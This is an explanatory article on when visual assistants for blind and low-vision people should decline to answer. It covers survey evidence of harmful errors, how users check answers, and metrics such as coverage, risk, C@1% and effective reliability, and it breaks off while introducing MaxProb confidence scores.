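# Selective abstention in AI systems whose users cannot check the answer: visual assistants for blind and low-vision people

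## Visual assistants and users who cannot check the answer

A visual assistant is an application that describes a photo or live camera view, or answers questions about it, for a blind or low-vision person. Low vision is partial sight that ordinary glasses cannot adequately correct. People use visual assistants to read their post, tell cans of food apart, pick out a shirt by colour and find out what is in a picture a friend sent. The user points a phone or camera glasses at an object, asks a question and hears the answer spoken aloud.

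Visual assistants sometimes give wrong answers. A sighted person who doubts an assistant's reading of a packet can look at the packet, but a blind person often has nothing to compare the answer with, and a guess sounds the same as a correct reading. Researchers have therefore studied selective abstention, in which an assistant declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Whether this helps depends on how well the assistant can identify those cases and on what the user loses when it doesn't answer.

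### From sighted helpers to vision-language models

The early services relied on sighted people to answer users' questions. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) presented one in which a blind user took a photo with an iPhone and spoke a question about it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, sent back answers, which the phone read aloud. Eleven blind people tried it for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average, and three answers cost about seven cents.

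Only 55 of the 82 photos contained what the user wanted to know. Seventeen were too blurry and nine too dark. Researchers call a question unanswerable if nobody could answer it from the image. Such questions are common here because people who cannot see the viewfinder will send many photos like these. Workers could say that they couldn't answer. When one user asked about the colour of a pillow, the first worker wrote "I can't tell", and sixteen seconds later another described it as soft green, blue and gold. Bigham and colleagues counted an accurate explanation of what was wrong with the photo as a correct answer, and by that measure the first reply was correct in 71 of 82 cases.

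Sending several answers had the side benefit of warning users when the workers disagreed. One user asked what temperature the oven was set to, and the workers replied 425, 400 and 450, the first adding that the image was hard to make out. Nobody who heard all three replies would rely on 425. A model that gives one answer provides no such warning unless somebody builds one in.

VizWiz allowed one question per photo. Be My Eyes, which connects users with sighted volunteers, and Aira, which charges for trained agents, use live video calls instead, so the helper can ask what the user wants and direct the camera. Some calls now go straight to businesses. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in August that customers of Tracfone, an American mobile phone company, can reach trained specialists by live video. VizWiz also left researchers 72,205 photos and questions from blind people to use as test material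 (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*).

Software such as Microsoft's Seeing AI took over part of the work. It reads text, looks up products by barcode, names colours and describes scenes. All 26 blind people interviewed in the autumn of 2023 for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) used it. At that time, users could not ask it follow-up questions about its descriptions. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, made this possible. Be My AI, a feature that Be My Eyes built on OpenAI's GPT-4, describes a photo and then answers questions about it. Seeing AI has since adopted models of the same type.

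On 1 October 2026 Google began to roll out Guided Vision, a live video mode for blind and low-vision users of its Gemini Live assistant. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that the mode describes the surroundings in real time, takes follow-up questions, and tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. The camera guidance addresses an old complaint from people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, who said that Seeing AI announced which edge of a document was in view but left them to work out which way to move the phone.

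### Answering, abstaining and refusing

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written or spoken question about an image, such as "how many milligrams?" about a photo of a pill bottle. A vision-language model tends to give a plausible answer even when the number is illegible, because its training rewards probable answers and does not teach it to judge whether the photo holds enough evidence. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) describes a woman holding two nearly identical medicine boxes who asks her phone about them, picks the one it points to, and discovers on double-checking that the instruction was wrong. Anders Søgaard, a University of Copenhagen professor, and his colleagues tested 13 models on tasks that visually impaired people had helped to choose. He told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most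 confident answers".

Søgaard was talking about tone, whereas a confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an answer and that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. An assistant might read "200 mg" from a sharp photo of the pill bottle with a score of 0.97, and read the same dose from a photo with glare across the label with a score of 0.55. The user hears the same words in both cases, but a designer can make the assistant respond differently depending on the score.

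That definition includes "meant to be" because the stated probability can be wrong. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) reports that Microsoft's captioning software gave a 98% chance that one photo showed a horse standing in a green field, when it actually showed an alligator crossing a golf course.

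An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because the answer might be wrong or the evidence is missing, as in "I can't read the strength because the label is turned away from the camera." It refuses when a content or privacy rule forbids the answer, however clear the photo is. For example, it might refuse to read out the patient's full name, even if the name is printed clearly on the same bottle. Abstentions and refusals can sound identical to the user, which is a problem because a better photo may help after an abstention but not after a refusal.

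### What the American Foundation for the Blind measured

The most useful figures on harm come from the American Foundation for the Blind, a US research and advocacy organisation. Between July and October 2025 it surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 of whom had a disability. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reported the general results in March. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, examined AI as assistive technology in more detail, including its use by 290 blind and low-vision people to describe images or read text aloud.

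Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 51% used AI description at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. They used it to read text (93%) and to get details about objects, such as what is in a can (76%). Sixty-one of them (21%) said the AI had made mistakes that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users, with and without other disabilities.

One respondent used an AI tool for help with tax forms that a screen reader could not handle, and the tool supplied information that would have led to serious filing mistakes. Another photographed a tube of skin medication, asked for the directions, and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day".

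Both respondents caught the error. The first checked the tax information with a human, and the second knew that ointment is not meant to be chewed. A survey can only record mistakes that people discovered. Someone who took the wrong dose because of an assistant's mistake, felt unwell and blamed something they ate would have answered no. So the 21% probably leaves out some harm. It may also include some near misses, since people differ over whether a mistake they caught in time has "hurt" them.

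The 21% figure is the share of people who recall at least one harmful mistake, however many answers they have had. An error rate is instead the share of all answers that are wrong, and measuring it requires a judge who can see the photos. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), such judges found 22.2% of answers to users' requests incorrect, which is close to 21% only by coincidence. The study used GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date.

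How often people use the tool also affects the comparison with sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users come to more harm because they cannot confirm a description by looking, and because some of them rely on it for financial and medical reading. Both explanations are plausible, but people who use a tool every day also have far more chances to get a bad answer. As an illustration, if every blind user asked one question a day for a year, every sighted user asked one a week, and each answer within a group carried the same small, independent chance of harm, the 21% would imply about one harmful answer in 1,500 for blind users, and the 9% about one in 550 for sighted users. Each answer would then be less risky for blind users. These rates are not estimates, but they show why we cannot tell from the survey how dangerous a single answer is. An error rate that looks tiny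 to a developer may still add up to a substantial risk for someone who asks every day.

The survey found a similar gap in automatic captions, which deaf and hard-of-hearing people often cannot check by listening.

| Users of AI | Number | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: blind or low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Description: sighted, other disability | 168 | 14 | 8% |
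| Description: no disability | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| Captions: deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions: hearing, other disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions: no disability | 315 | 14 | 4% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts, but Hanuschock and Silverman report 15% for hearing caption users with other disabilities, perhaps because some of them skipped the question. The survey had only 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users, so their 24% could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 37%. The gap between them and the 4% of nondisabled users is still too large to attribute to chance. One caption user saw the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. Another wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." The problem therefore extends beyond cameras to other cases where people rely on a machine to convert information from a form they cannot perceive, and so cannot check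 the result against the original.

The survey results call for some caution because everyone surveyed was an AI user, which leaves out people who gave up on these tools after a bad experience, and about 72% of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree.

The respondents also rated accuracy. Among users of AI description, 59% of disabled people and 52% of nondisabled people called the descriptions "mostly accurate". More than a third of the disabled users in that comparison were sighted, so the difference doesn't show that blind people overrate descriptions because they can't see the errors. People who mostly have printed text read to them may also give higher ratings because they are giving the software an easier task.

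### How blind people check an answer

Blind users do a good deal of checking, much of it without help. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed people who, with one exception, were totally blind or had only light perception. They advised newcomers to try an assistant first on things they already knew. One had tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell.

Users can check many answers by touch. When an application described one package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", its owner felt the cellophane and recognised a three-pack of corn on the cob. Another interviewee rejected Seeing AI's answer about the colour of a dress shirt because the fabric was that of the lavender shirt, not a light blue one. Another shakes cans to help identify them. Users can also correct errors in text from context. A listener who hears a web address end in "dot corn", or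 a snack called "Heetos", corrects the error without thinking about it.

People also look for another source. They ask a partner, or the driver who has come to pick them up. They retake the photo, change modes within an application, try a second application, or get out an old portable scanner. One interviewee had Be My AI read the extension number off an office phone to give to family for emergencies, then dialled the number to check it and reached the school counsellor's line instead.

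Dialling the number was a strong check because the result did not depend on a model or on anyone's eyesight. Other checks, such as comparing two applications, are weaker than they seem. One interviewee photographed a room with two applications and got a clock from one and a hat from the other. At least one answer was wrong, and the interviewee had no way to tell which, or whether both were. Agreement might have been weak evidence too. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues noted in 2025 that Be My AI and Seeing AI both ran on GPT-4-class models or equally advanced ones, and two applications with closely related models may well misread the same blurred photo in the same way.

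Challenging the assistant is a weak way to check its answer. When Be My AI described a white cane as a hiking pole, the user asked whether it might be a white cane, and Be My AI kept to its answer. When another user told it that an extension number was wrong, it apologised. Users can't infer much from either response, because a model can stick to a wrong answer or apologise for a right one.

Some errors give the user no reason to check. Seeing AI turned "10/01" on a work document into a sentence about completing the paperwork by October 1st, but the date was January 10th. The sentence contained no strange words, the user could not check the date by touch, and an October deadline was plausible. These interviews predate the current generation of assistants, and a newer model may handle that particular form better, but better models do not remove the difficulty. As obvious mistakes become rarer,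 plausible ones may make up a larger share of the errors that remain, and a user who rarely hears "Heetos" also gets fewer reminders to be careful.

Long answers may make this worse. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe an experiment by Huh and colleagues in which 20 blind and low-vision people scored six models' answers to VizWiz questions. The participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct, so complaints about length may be about more than style. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives lengthy answers when users need one specific piece of information.

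Years earlier, MacLeod and colleagues had seen people believe wrong captions from much cruder software. They gave six blind Twitter users a feed of 14 tweets with machine-written captions, four of which were completely wrong. They warned the participants that an algorithm had written the captions and that some would be wrong, and many captions began with a disclaimer. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton said that some people think our best days are behind us, and urged readers to prove them wrong. The photo showed Clinton walking on stage, but the caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night.

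One participant had just told the researchers that she trusted captions only about half the time and always asked her daughter before sharing a photo. Yet she decided that the picture must show an older man on a skateboard, which would fit the message about best days, and said she would probably have shared it. Other participants also invented stories to reconcile captions with tweets that didn't fit them. This is reasonable when a careful person wrote the caption, but when the caption is a bad guess, the invented story makes it seem better supported than it is.

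Six people is a small sample, so MacLeod and colleagues followed up with an online experiment on 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each heard ten captioned tweets. For half of the participants, the captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's..."), and for the other half, the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but..."). When the caption clashed with the tweet, people who heard about the chance of error trusted the caption less, as they should, but the difference was small (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale). When the caption matched the tweet, the framing made no difference to trust. Expressing confidence in numbers or in words ("I'm pretty sure") worked about equally well.

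The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed seven years later disagreed about whether they wanted such signals. One said that an 80% accuracy figure on a scanned page would save time, because they would know to find a human reader. Another had too much going on to listen to it: "Either it's working or it's not working." A third questioned where a trustworthy percentage could come from, since the software has only its own measurements to go on and cannot compare its reading with the original document. That is correct for a single photo, but a developer can test the software on thousands of photos whose answers are known and learn how often an answer with a score of 0.9 is right.

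### The case against abstaining

An abstention leaves a blind person without the information they asked for, and many users would rather have an imperfect answer. One of the six people in the caption study by MacLeod and colleagues, a 24-year-old software developer, was taken aback when he heard how far off some captions had been. He still preferred "more information that could be wrong", on the ground that he could decide for himself whether to trust it. (The woman with the skateboarder preferred less information that she could rely on.)

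The alternative to a machine's answer is usually a person, who may be slow, cost money or be unavailable. Helpers can also get tired of being asked. The same woman reported that her daughter had begun to groan at requests to describe pictures, and that she would respond by pleading for just a few words. A helper also sees whatever is in front of the camera. Hanuschock and Silverman asked users of AI description how they would want to read sensitive material, and 60% preferred AI to a human reader, provided that the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If it shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users still preferred the AI. Privacy is therefore a reason to prefer an imperfect machine answer to a volunteer on a video call only if the tool keeps the images private, which an assistant that uploads a bank statement to a company's servers does not do.

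Systems also decline when they should not. A totally blind respondent to the Foundation's survey complained of "always being told there isn't enough light" in places where there surely was. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues described spending six minutes looking for the barcode on a soda from a Mexican grocery, after which Seeing AI reported that it could not recognise the product. A more cautious system might well decline most often on products and languages missing from its developers' data, so the same people would repeatedly get no answer.

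This evidence is a strong argument against an assistant that abstains whenever it is uncertain. An assistant that declined to read any page with an uncertain character would withhold documents that its users can now understand despite misreadings such as "dot corn". The evidence is a much weaker argument against declining to read a dose. The respondent with the ointment was lucky that the wrong answer was absurd, and would not have noticed "apply four times a day" in place of "apply twice a day". That respondent has now stopped using AI for such tasks and will always confirm with a human, so this user would lose little if the assistant said early on, "I can't read this reliably."

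The software developer's argument is harder to rebut because it is about who gets to decide whether to trust an answer. But he can only decide that if he has some sign of which answers are doubtful. Many of the captions in his session included wording that indicated how confident the system was, and the participants mostly believed the incorrect captions anyway.

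## Measuring the trade-off between questions answered and errors

To decide how cautious an assistant should be, a developer must measure how many questions it answers and how often those answers are wrong. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) adapted the usual measures from older research on classifiers and gave blind users as a leading example of people who need them.

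### The selective model

Whitehead and colleagues describe a system that can abstain as a selective model, h = (f, g). Here f is an ordinary question-answering model, which produces an answer to every question, and g is a selection function, which outputs 1 if the user should get that answer and 0 if the system should abstain. If x stands for a photo together with its question, then

$$h(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

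Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold and outputs 1 when the score is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the user would hear the dose from the sharp photo of the pill bottle (score 0.97) but not from the one with glare (0.55). The score can come from the answering model's own probabilities or from a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

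Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. For a test set D of |D| questions,

$$\mathcal{C}(g)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} g(x_i)$$

Risk is the average error on the questions that the system answers:

$$\mathcal{R}(f,g)=\frac{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\bigl(1-\mathrm{Acc}(f(x_i),y_i)\bigr)\,g(x_i)}{\mathcal{C}(g)}$$

Here yᵢ is the reference answers people gave to question i, and Acc is the accuracy of the system's answer, from 0 to 1. Declined questions have g = 0, so they add nothing to the sum.

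The 2022 paper is the better source for anyone implementing the formula, because *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) omits the 1/|D| from the numerator. If a system answers five out of ten questions and gets one of those five wrong, the formula as printed there gives a risk of 1/0.5, or 200%, instead of the correct 20%. The paper's results are all of a normal size, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

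### Ten questions worked by hand

Suppose a user asks ten questions in a day and each answer is either right or wrong. The table sorts these hypothetical answers by confidence score.

| Question | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is in this can? | 0.98 | right |
| What colour is this shirt? | 0.96 | right |
| Who is this letter from? | 0.93 | right |
| How many milligrams are these tablets? | 0.90 | wrong |
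| Is the light on? | 0.84 | right |
| What does this sign say? | 0.77 | right |
| Which bottle is the shampoo? | 0.70 | right |
| What colour are these socks? | 0.58 | wrong |
| What is the oven set to? | 0.41 | right |
| When does this milk expire? | 0.30 | wrong |

Three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
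| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces coverage, and it usually raises risk, but not at every step. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80, the assistant withholds two right answers (the sign and the shampoo) but still gives the wrong dose. It then answers five questions with one error, so risk rises to 20%. A stricter threshold lowers risk only if the answers it removes are wrong more often than the ones it leaves. If the score had ranked all seven right answers above all three wrong ones, the assistant could have answered 70% of the questions with no errors.

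### Partial credit

Real test sets are harder to score because a question can have several acceptable answers. Whitehead and colleagues used VQA v2, a large public collection in which ten people answered each question about a photo. In their examples, some people describe the weather as "sunny" and others as "nice" or "clear". The standard VQA accuracy gives an answer min(m/3, 1) points, where m is the number of people who gave the same answer, and averages this over the ten ways of leaving one person out. An answer scores 0.3 if it matches one person, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more.

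A risk of 1% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that one answer in a hundred is wrong. A hundred answers that each matched three people would have a risk of 10%, even if every answer was acceptable. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models that Whitehead and colleagues tested, had an accuracy of 70%. Because of partial credit, even a perfect selection function would let it answer at most 65.7% of the questions at 1% risk, compared with slightly more than 70% if answers were only right or wrong.

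Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. If nine people read a label as 200 mg and one misread it as 500 mg, a model that answers "500 mg" gets 0.3. For questions like that, a deployer should score answers as right or wrong.

### The risk-coverage curve and C@1%

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AUC, lower is better) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For the ten questions, the risks after one answer, two answers and so on up to ten average 0.153. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this is the expected risk if the target coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. No service picks its coverage that way, and much of the area comes from settings that a cautious service would never use, but the area is useful to researchers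 comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold.

The area also gives a few confident errors a great deal of weight. Suppose the wrong dose had scored highest, swapping places with the can. The assistant would still get seven answers right and three wrong, but the area would more than double, from 0.153 to 0.337, because an error in the first answer makes the error rate 100% after one answer, 50% after two, and so on. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of errors by all questions asked, answered or not, before averaging. On that measure, the swap raises the figure only from 0.11 to 0.14. Confident errors may deserve extra weight because they are the ones a blind user can't catch, but a deployer should choose that weight deliberately, not let it result from dividing by a small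 number of answers. On five of the six data sets examined in the paper, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of methods.

Coverage at 1% risk (C@1%), one point on the curve, is the largest share of questions the system can answer while getting at most 1% of those answers wrong. In the example it is 30%, because the fourth answer is wrong and one error in four is far above 1%. One wrong answer exceeds the 1% limit in any group of fewer than 100 answers, so a small trial can't measure C@1% properly. A system that answers a tenth of the questions it is asked needs at least 1,000 test questions to make one error and stay within the limit. Whitehead and colleagues used about 106,000 test questions.

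| Selection function for CLIP-ViL | C@1% | C@5% | C@20% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own highest probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 82.3% | 10.8 |
| Trained selection function | 15.7% | 37.9% | 82.7% | 10.2 |
| Perfect selection function | 65.7% | 71.9% | 87.5% | 5.3 |

A model that gets about 70% of the answers right could thus answer only 7% of the questions at 1% risk when it used its own probabilities to choose them. Training a selection function more than doubled that share. At 20% risk the gain almost disappeared, and the area under the curve fell by only about 6%. Comparing the two systems by area alone would therefore miss most of the benefit to a service that can tolerate few errors. Accuracy is also a poor guide. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but its C@1% was slightly lower with raw probabilities.

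Coverage also depends on the questions used to measure it. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a selection function that checks which parts of the image the model zoomed in on. On one set of high-resolution photos, the system could answer 95% of the questions at 5% risk. On VizWiz questions from blind users, it could answer only 8% even at 20% risk, and OpenAI's o3 reached 12%. Both companies have since released stronger models, which will have different figures. But a deployer who reads "95% coverage" in a product announcement should still ask who took the photos used in the test.

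### Putting a price on a wrong answer

C@1% requires somebody to pick the 1%. It can be easier to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. Whitehead and colleagues built effective reliability on that comparison. The deployer chooses a penalty c, and each question scores

$$\Phi_c(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Acc}(x) & \text{if the system answers and } \mathrm{Acc}(x)>0\\ -c & \text{if the system answers and } \mathrm{Acc}(x)=0\\ 0 & \text{if the system abstains}\end{cases}$$

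The system's effective reliability is its average score over all questions. When answers can only be right or wrong, c is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer.

In the ten-question example with c = 1, the threshold of 0.65 gives six right answers and one wrong, for a score of (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Answering everything scores 0.4, and the strict threshold of 0.92 scores 0.3. With c = 10, the strict threshold has the highest score, still 0.3, while the 0.65 threshold scores (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4 and answering everything scores −2.3.

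The penalty also determines when the system should answer. Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. Giving it earns 1 with probability p and −c with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better on average when

$$p-c(1-p)>0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The system should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.50 for c = 1, above 0.909 for c = 10 and above 0.990 for c = 100. If the scores in the example were true probabilities, a system with a penalty of 10 would withhold the wrong dose, because its score of 0.90 is just below the threshold, but would give it at a score of 0.92.

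Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same rule in reverse, deriving the penalty from the threshold. They propose tests in which a model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, which implies a threshold of 0.8, to systems that look up documents before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between problems, applications and groups of users. The formula turns a penalty into a threshold, but somebody still has to decide how many correctly read labels justify one wrong dose, and the people who will hear the answers should help decide.

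The results for CLIP-ViL show how much the penalty matters. The table gives effective reliability multiplied by 100, as Whitehead and colleagues report it. They chose each threshold on separate validation data.

| Penalty c | Score when answering everything | Score with trained selection function | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1% | 18.2% |
| 10 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6% | 5.4% |
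| 100 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The score of −2,163 can be reconstructed from the model's error rate and accuracy. About 22.3% of its answers matched none of the ten people's answers. Each of these loses 100 points, which lowers the average score by 22.3 points per question, while the 70% accuracy adds only 0.7. The result is −21.6 points per question, or about −2,163 on the table's scale.

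With the trained selection function, the system answered 11% of the questions and scored 8.00, or 0.08 points per question. A perfect selection function would have scored 70.01, the same as the model's accuracy. At this penalty, the 2022 system was slightly better than an assistant that never answered, which would have scored zero, and far better than one that answered every question.

The score of 8.00 depends on very few errors. Working back from the published coverage and risk, about one question in 3,000 received a completely wrong answer, or about 35 in the whole test. Each of these subtracts 100 points, so a few mistakes in the reference answers could distort the score. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked the penalised answers by hand and found that, across all the models, about 93% were wrong. In the run they checked for CLIP-ViL, removing the penalty from the remaining answers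 raised the score from 8.74 to 9.31 and did not change the order of the selection functions.

A more serious problem for a deployer is that the penalty applies only to answers with an accuracy of exactly zero. The answer "500 mg", which one person in ten gave after a misreading, would score +0.3 even with c set to 100.

### Charging for abstention

Effective reliability gives an abstention zero points, so it ignores the burden of leaving someone without an answer, such as the time lost by the user who spent six minutes on a soda's barcode for nothing. Whitehead and colleagues based their measure on an older one whose inventors suggested a negative score for abstaining. Whitehead's team chose zero so that a model that abstains exactly when it is wrong gets a score equal to its accuracy, which gives a clear upper limit.

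*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a text-only test of factual knowledge, shows the disadvantage clearly. It awards 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. That defence is weaker for a visual assistant with a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, because the best system in the 2022 tests declined almost nine questions in ten at that penalty.

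The remedy is to charge a cost a for each abstention. Answering is then the better choice when

$$p-c(1-p)>-a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

The system should answer as long as the chance of error is below (1 + a)/(1 + c). If going without an answer hurts the user as much as a right answer helps (a = 1), the acceptable chance of error is double what it is at a = 0, whatever the penalty. It rises from 9.1% to 18.2% for c = 10, and from 1% to 2% for c = 100. For c = 1 it rises from 50% to 100%, so the system should always answer. Abstaining does little harm when a sighted colleague is at the next desk, but much more when the user is alone and has to guess which bottle holds the eye drops.

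With this penalty included, the rule is one engineers have used for more than half a century. Chow's rule, derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is that when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, a pattern-recognition system should reject the input instead of classifying it. If an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a smaller penalty ε, and a right answer has none, the system should answer when the chance of error is below ε. Effective reliability can be expressed in these terms by measuring how far each outcome falls short of a right answer. A wrong answer falls short by 1 + c and an abstention by 1 + a, so ε = (1 + a)/(1 + c), the same limit as before.

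A deployer who can't put a figure on ε can set a threshold in other ways. Franc and colleagues observe that the penalty for abstaining is hard to specify when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, as when an error causes an overdose and an abstention causes a ten-minute wait. They prove that whether a developer starts from a penalty for abstaining, a limit on risk or a minimum coverage, the best strategy is to answer when the expected error is below some threshold and abstain when it is above. (Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random.) A service can therefore start from whichever of the three numbers it can best justify.

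All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal when a system only estimates them. If the system is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, each class needs its own threshold. In tests on aerial and radar images of English farmland with five types of ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rate for both classifiers. However, they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on that experiment, and it also applies to an assistant whose scores mean different things for printed text and for colours.

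### One average for shirts and medicine

Risk counts every answered question equally, so a service can meet a 1% limit while giving dangerous answers. Suppose a service gives 100 answers. Ninety are about the colours of clothes, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and 10 are about doses, each with a 9% chance. The expected number of errors is 0.09 + 0.90 = 0.99, just inside the limit, because the low risk on the colour questions offsets the high risk on the dose questions. The same can happen under the optimal strategy that Franc and colleagues derive for a risk limit, where the cut-off for a single answer is never stricter than the limit on the average and can be much looser.

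Effective reliability with a single penalty avoids that failure, since every answer has to clear the threshold on its own, but it applies the same threshold to a shirt's colour as to a medicine dose. With c = 100, an assistant that was 97% sure of a colour would not answer. A deployer can instead vary the penalty with the question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which each input has its own cost of rejection. Under effective reliability, a service might set c = 1 for colours and c = 100 for doses, and so answer colour questions when its confidence is above 0.50 and dose questions only when it is above 0.99.

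It is hard to know which case applies. "How many milligrams?" is easy to classify, but "What does this say?" could refer to a birthday card or a bottle of warfarin, and the assistant has to recognise the bottle before it knows how careful to be. When it can't tell, it would be safer to assume the higher penalty. Developers who train the model itself to abstain face a related problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a set reward and penalty fixes one tolerance for risk, which users can't change afterwards. The paper's method trains models to adjust to a confidence target stated in the request. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed to produce distinct behaviour for different targets.

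Even within one type of question, risk needs to be reported with coverage. Someone who asks ten questions a day asks 3,650 a year. If answers were simply right or wrong, that person would hear about 36 wrong answers a year at 1% risk and full coverage. At 1% risk and CLIP-ViL's 15.7% coverage, they would hear about six, and the system would abstain more than 3,000 times. The user can judge from the risk how far to trust an answer they have just heard. To estimate how many wrong answers to expect over the year, they need the share of all questions that end in an undetected error, which Traub and colleagues call generalised risk.

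### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

To calculate C@1%, researchers run the system on a test set, look at which answers were wrong, and report the highest coverage that any threshold would have allowed within the 1% error limit. This is a fair way to compare selection functions, because a badly chosen threshold can't lower a good function's score. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on questions about video and sound, reports maximum coverage for the same reason. But a live service has to set its threshold before the questions arrive, so C@1% is the best coverage it could have achieved with hindsight.

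When new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, the actual risk differs modestly from the target. For the VisualBERT model with a trained selection function, Whitehead and colleagues set a threshold for 1% risk on validation data and got 1.22% on the test set. They reasonably describe such differences as small, though a service that promised 1% would be making about a fifth more errors than promised.

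The two kinds of measure can also rank systems differently. Dancette and colleagues tested models on a mix of questions, a tenth of which came from people trying to fool such systems. They had set the thresholds for effective reliability beforehand, using ordinary questions.

| System | C@1% | Effective reliability, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OFA-Large, standard selection function | 22.7% | 4.9 |
| OFA-Base, selection function trained by the new method | 21.6% | 10.9 |

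The larger model scores slightly higher on C@1%, but less than half as high as the smaller one when the threshold is fixed in advance. The threshold may not explain the whole reversal, because effective reliability also treats partly right answers differently. Still, the second column is closer to what would happen in a real service, so a deployer comparing products should ask what coverage and risk each one achieved on one set of questions with a threshold fixed on another.

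## How a system estimates whether its answer is right

Confidence scores need to rank right answers above wrong ones. If both get the same scores, no threshold will separate them, and a service that chooses its threshold carefully may still abstain on the wrong questions. Ideally the scores are also well calibrated, which means they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Poor calibration is the smaller problem because a developer who finds that only 70% of the answers scored at 0.95 are right can move the threshold.

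Researchers developed the basic methods for estimating whether an answer to a visual question is right in 2022 and 2023, mostly on models that picked answers from a fixed list. Vision-language models generate free-form answers, and many are available only through a company's servers, so developers have had to adapt or replace those methods.

### MaxProb and vector scaling

The CLIP-ViL model that Whitehead and colleagues tested gives every answer on a long list a raw score z. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

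$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model gives the answer with the highest probability, and a method called MaxProb uses that probability as the confidence score. MaxProb needs no training or extra computation.

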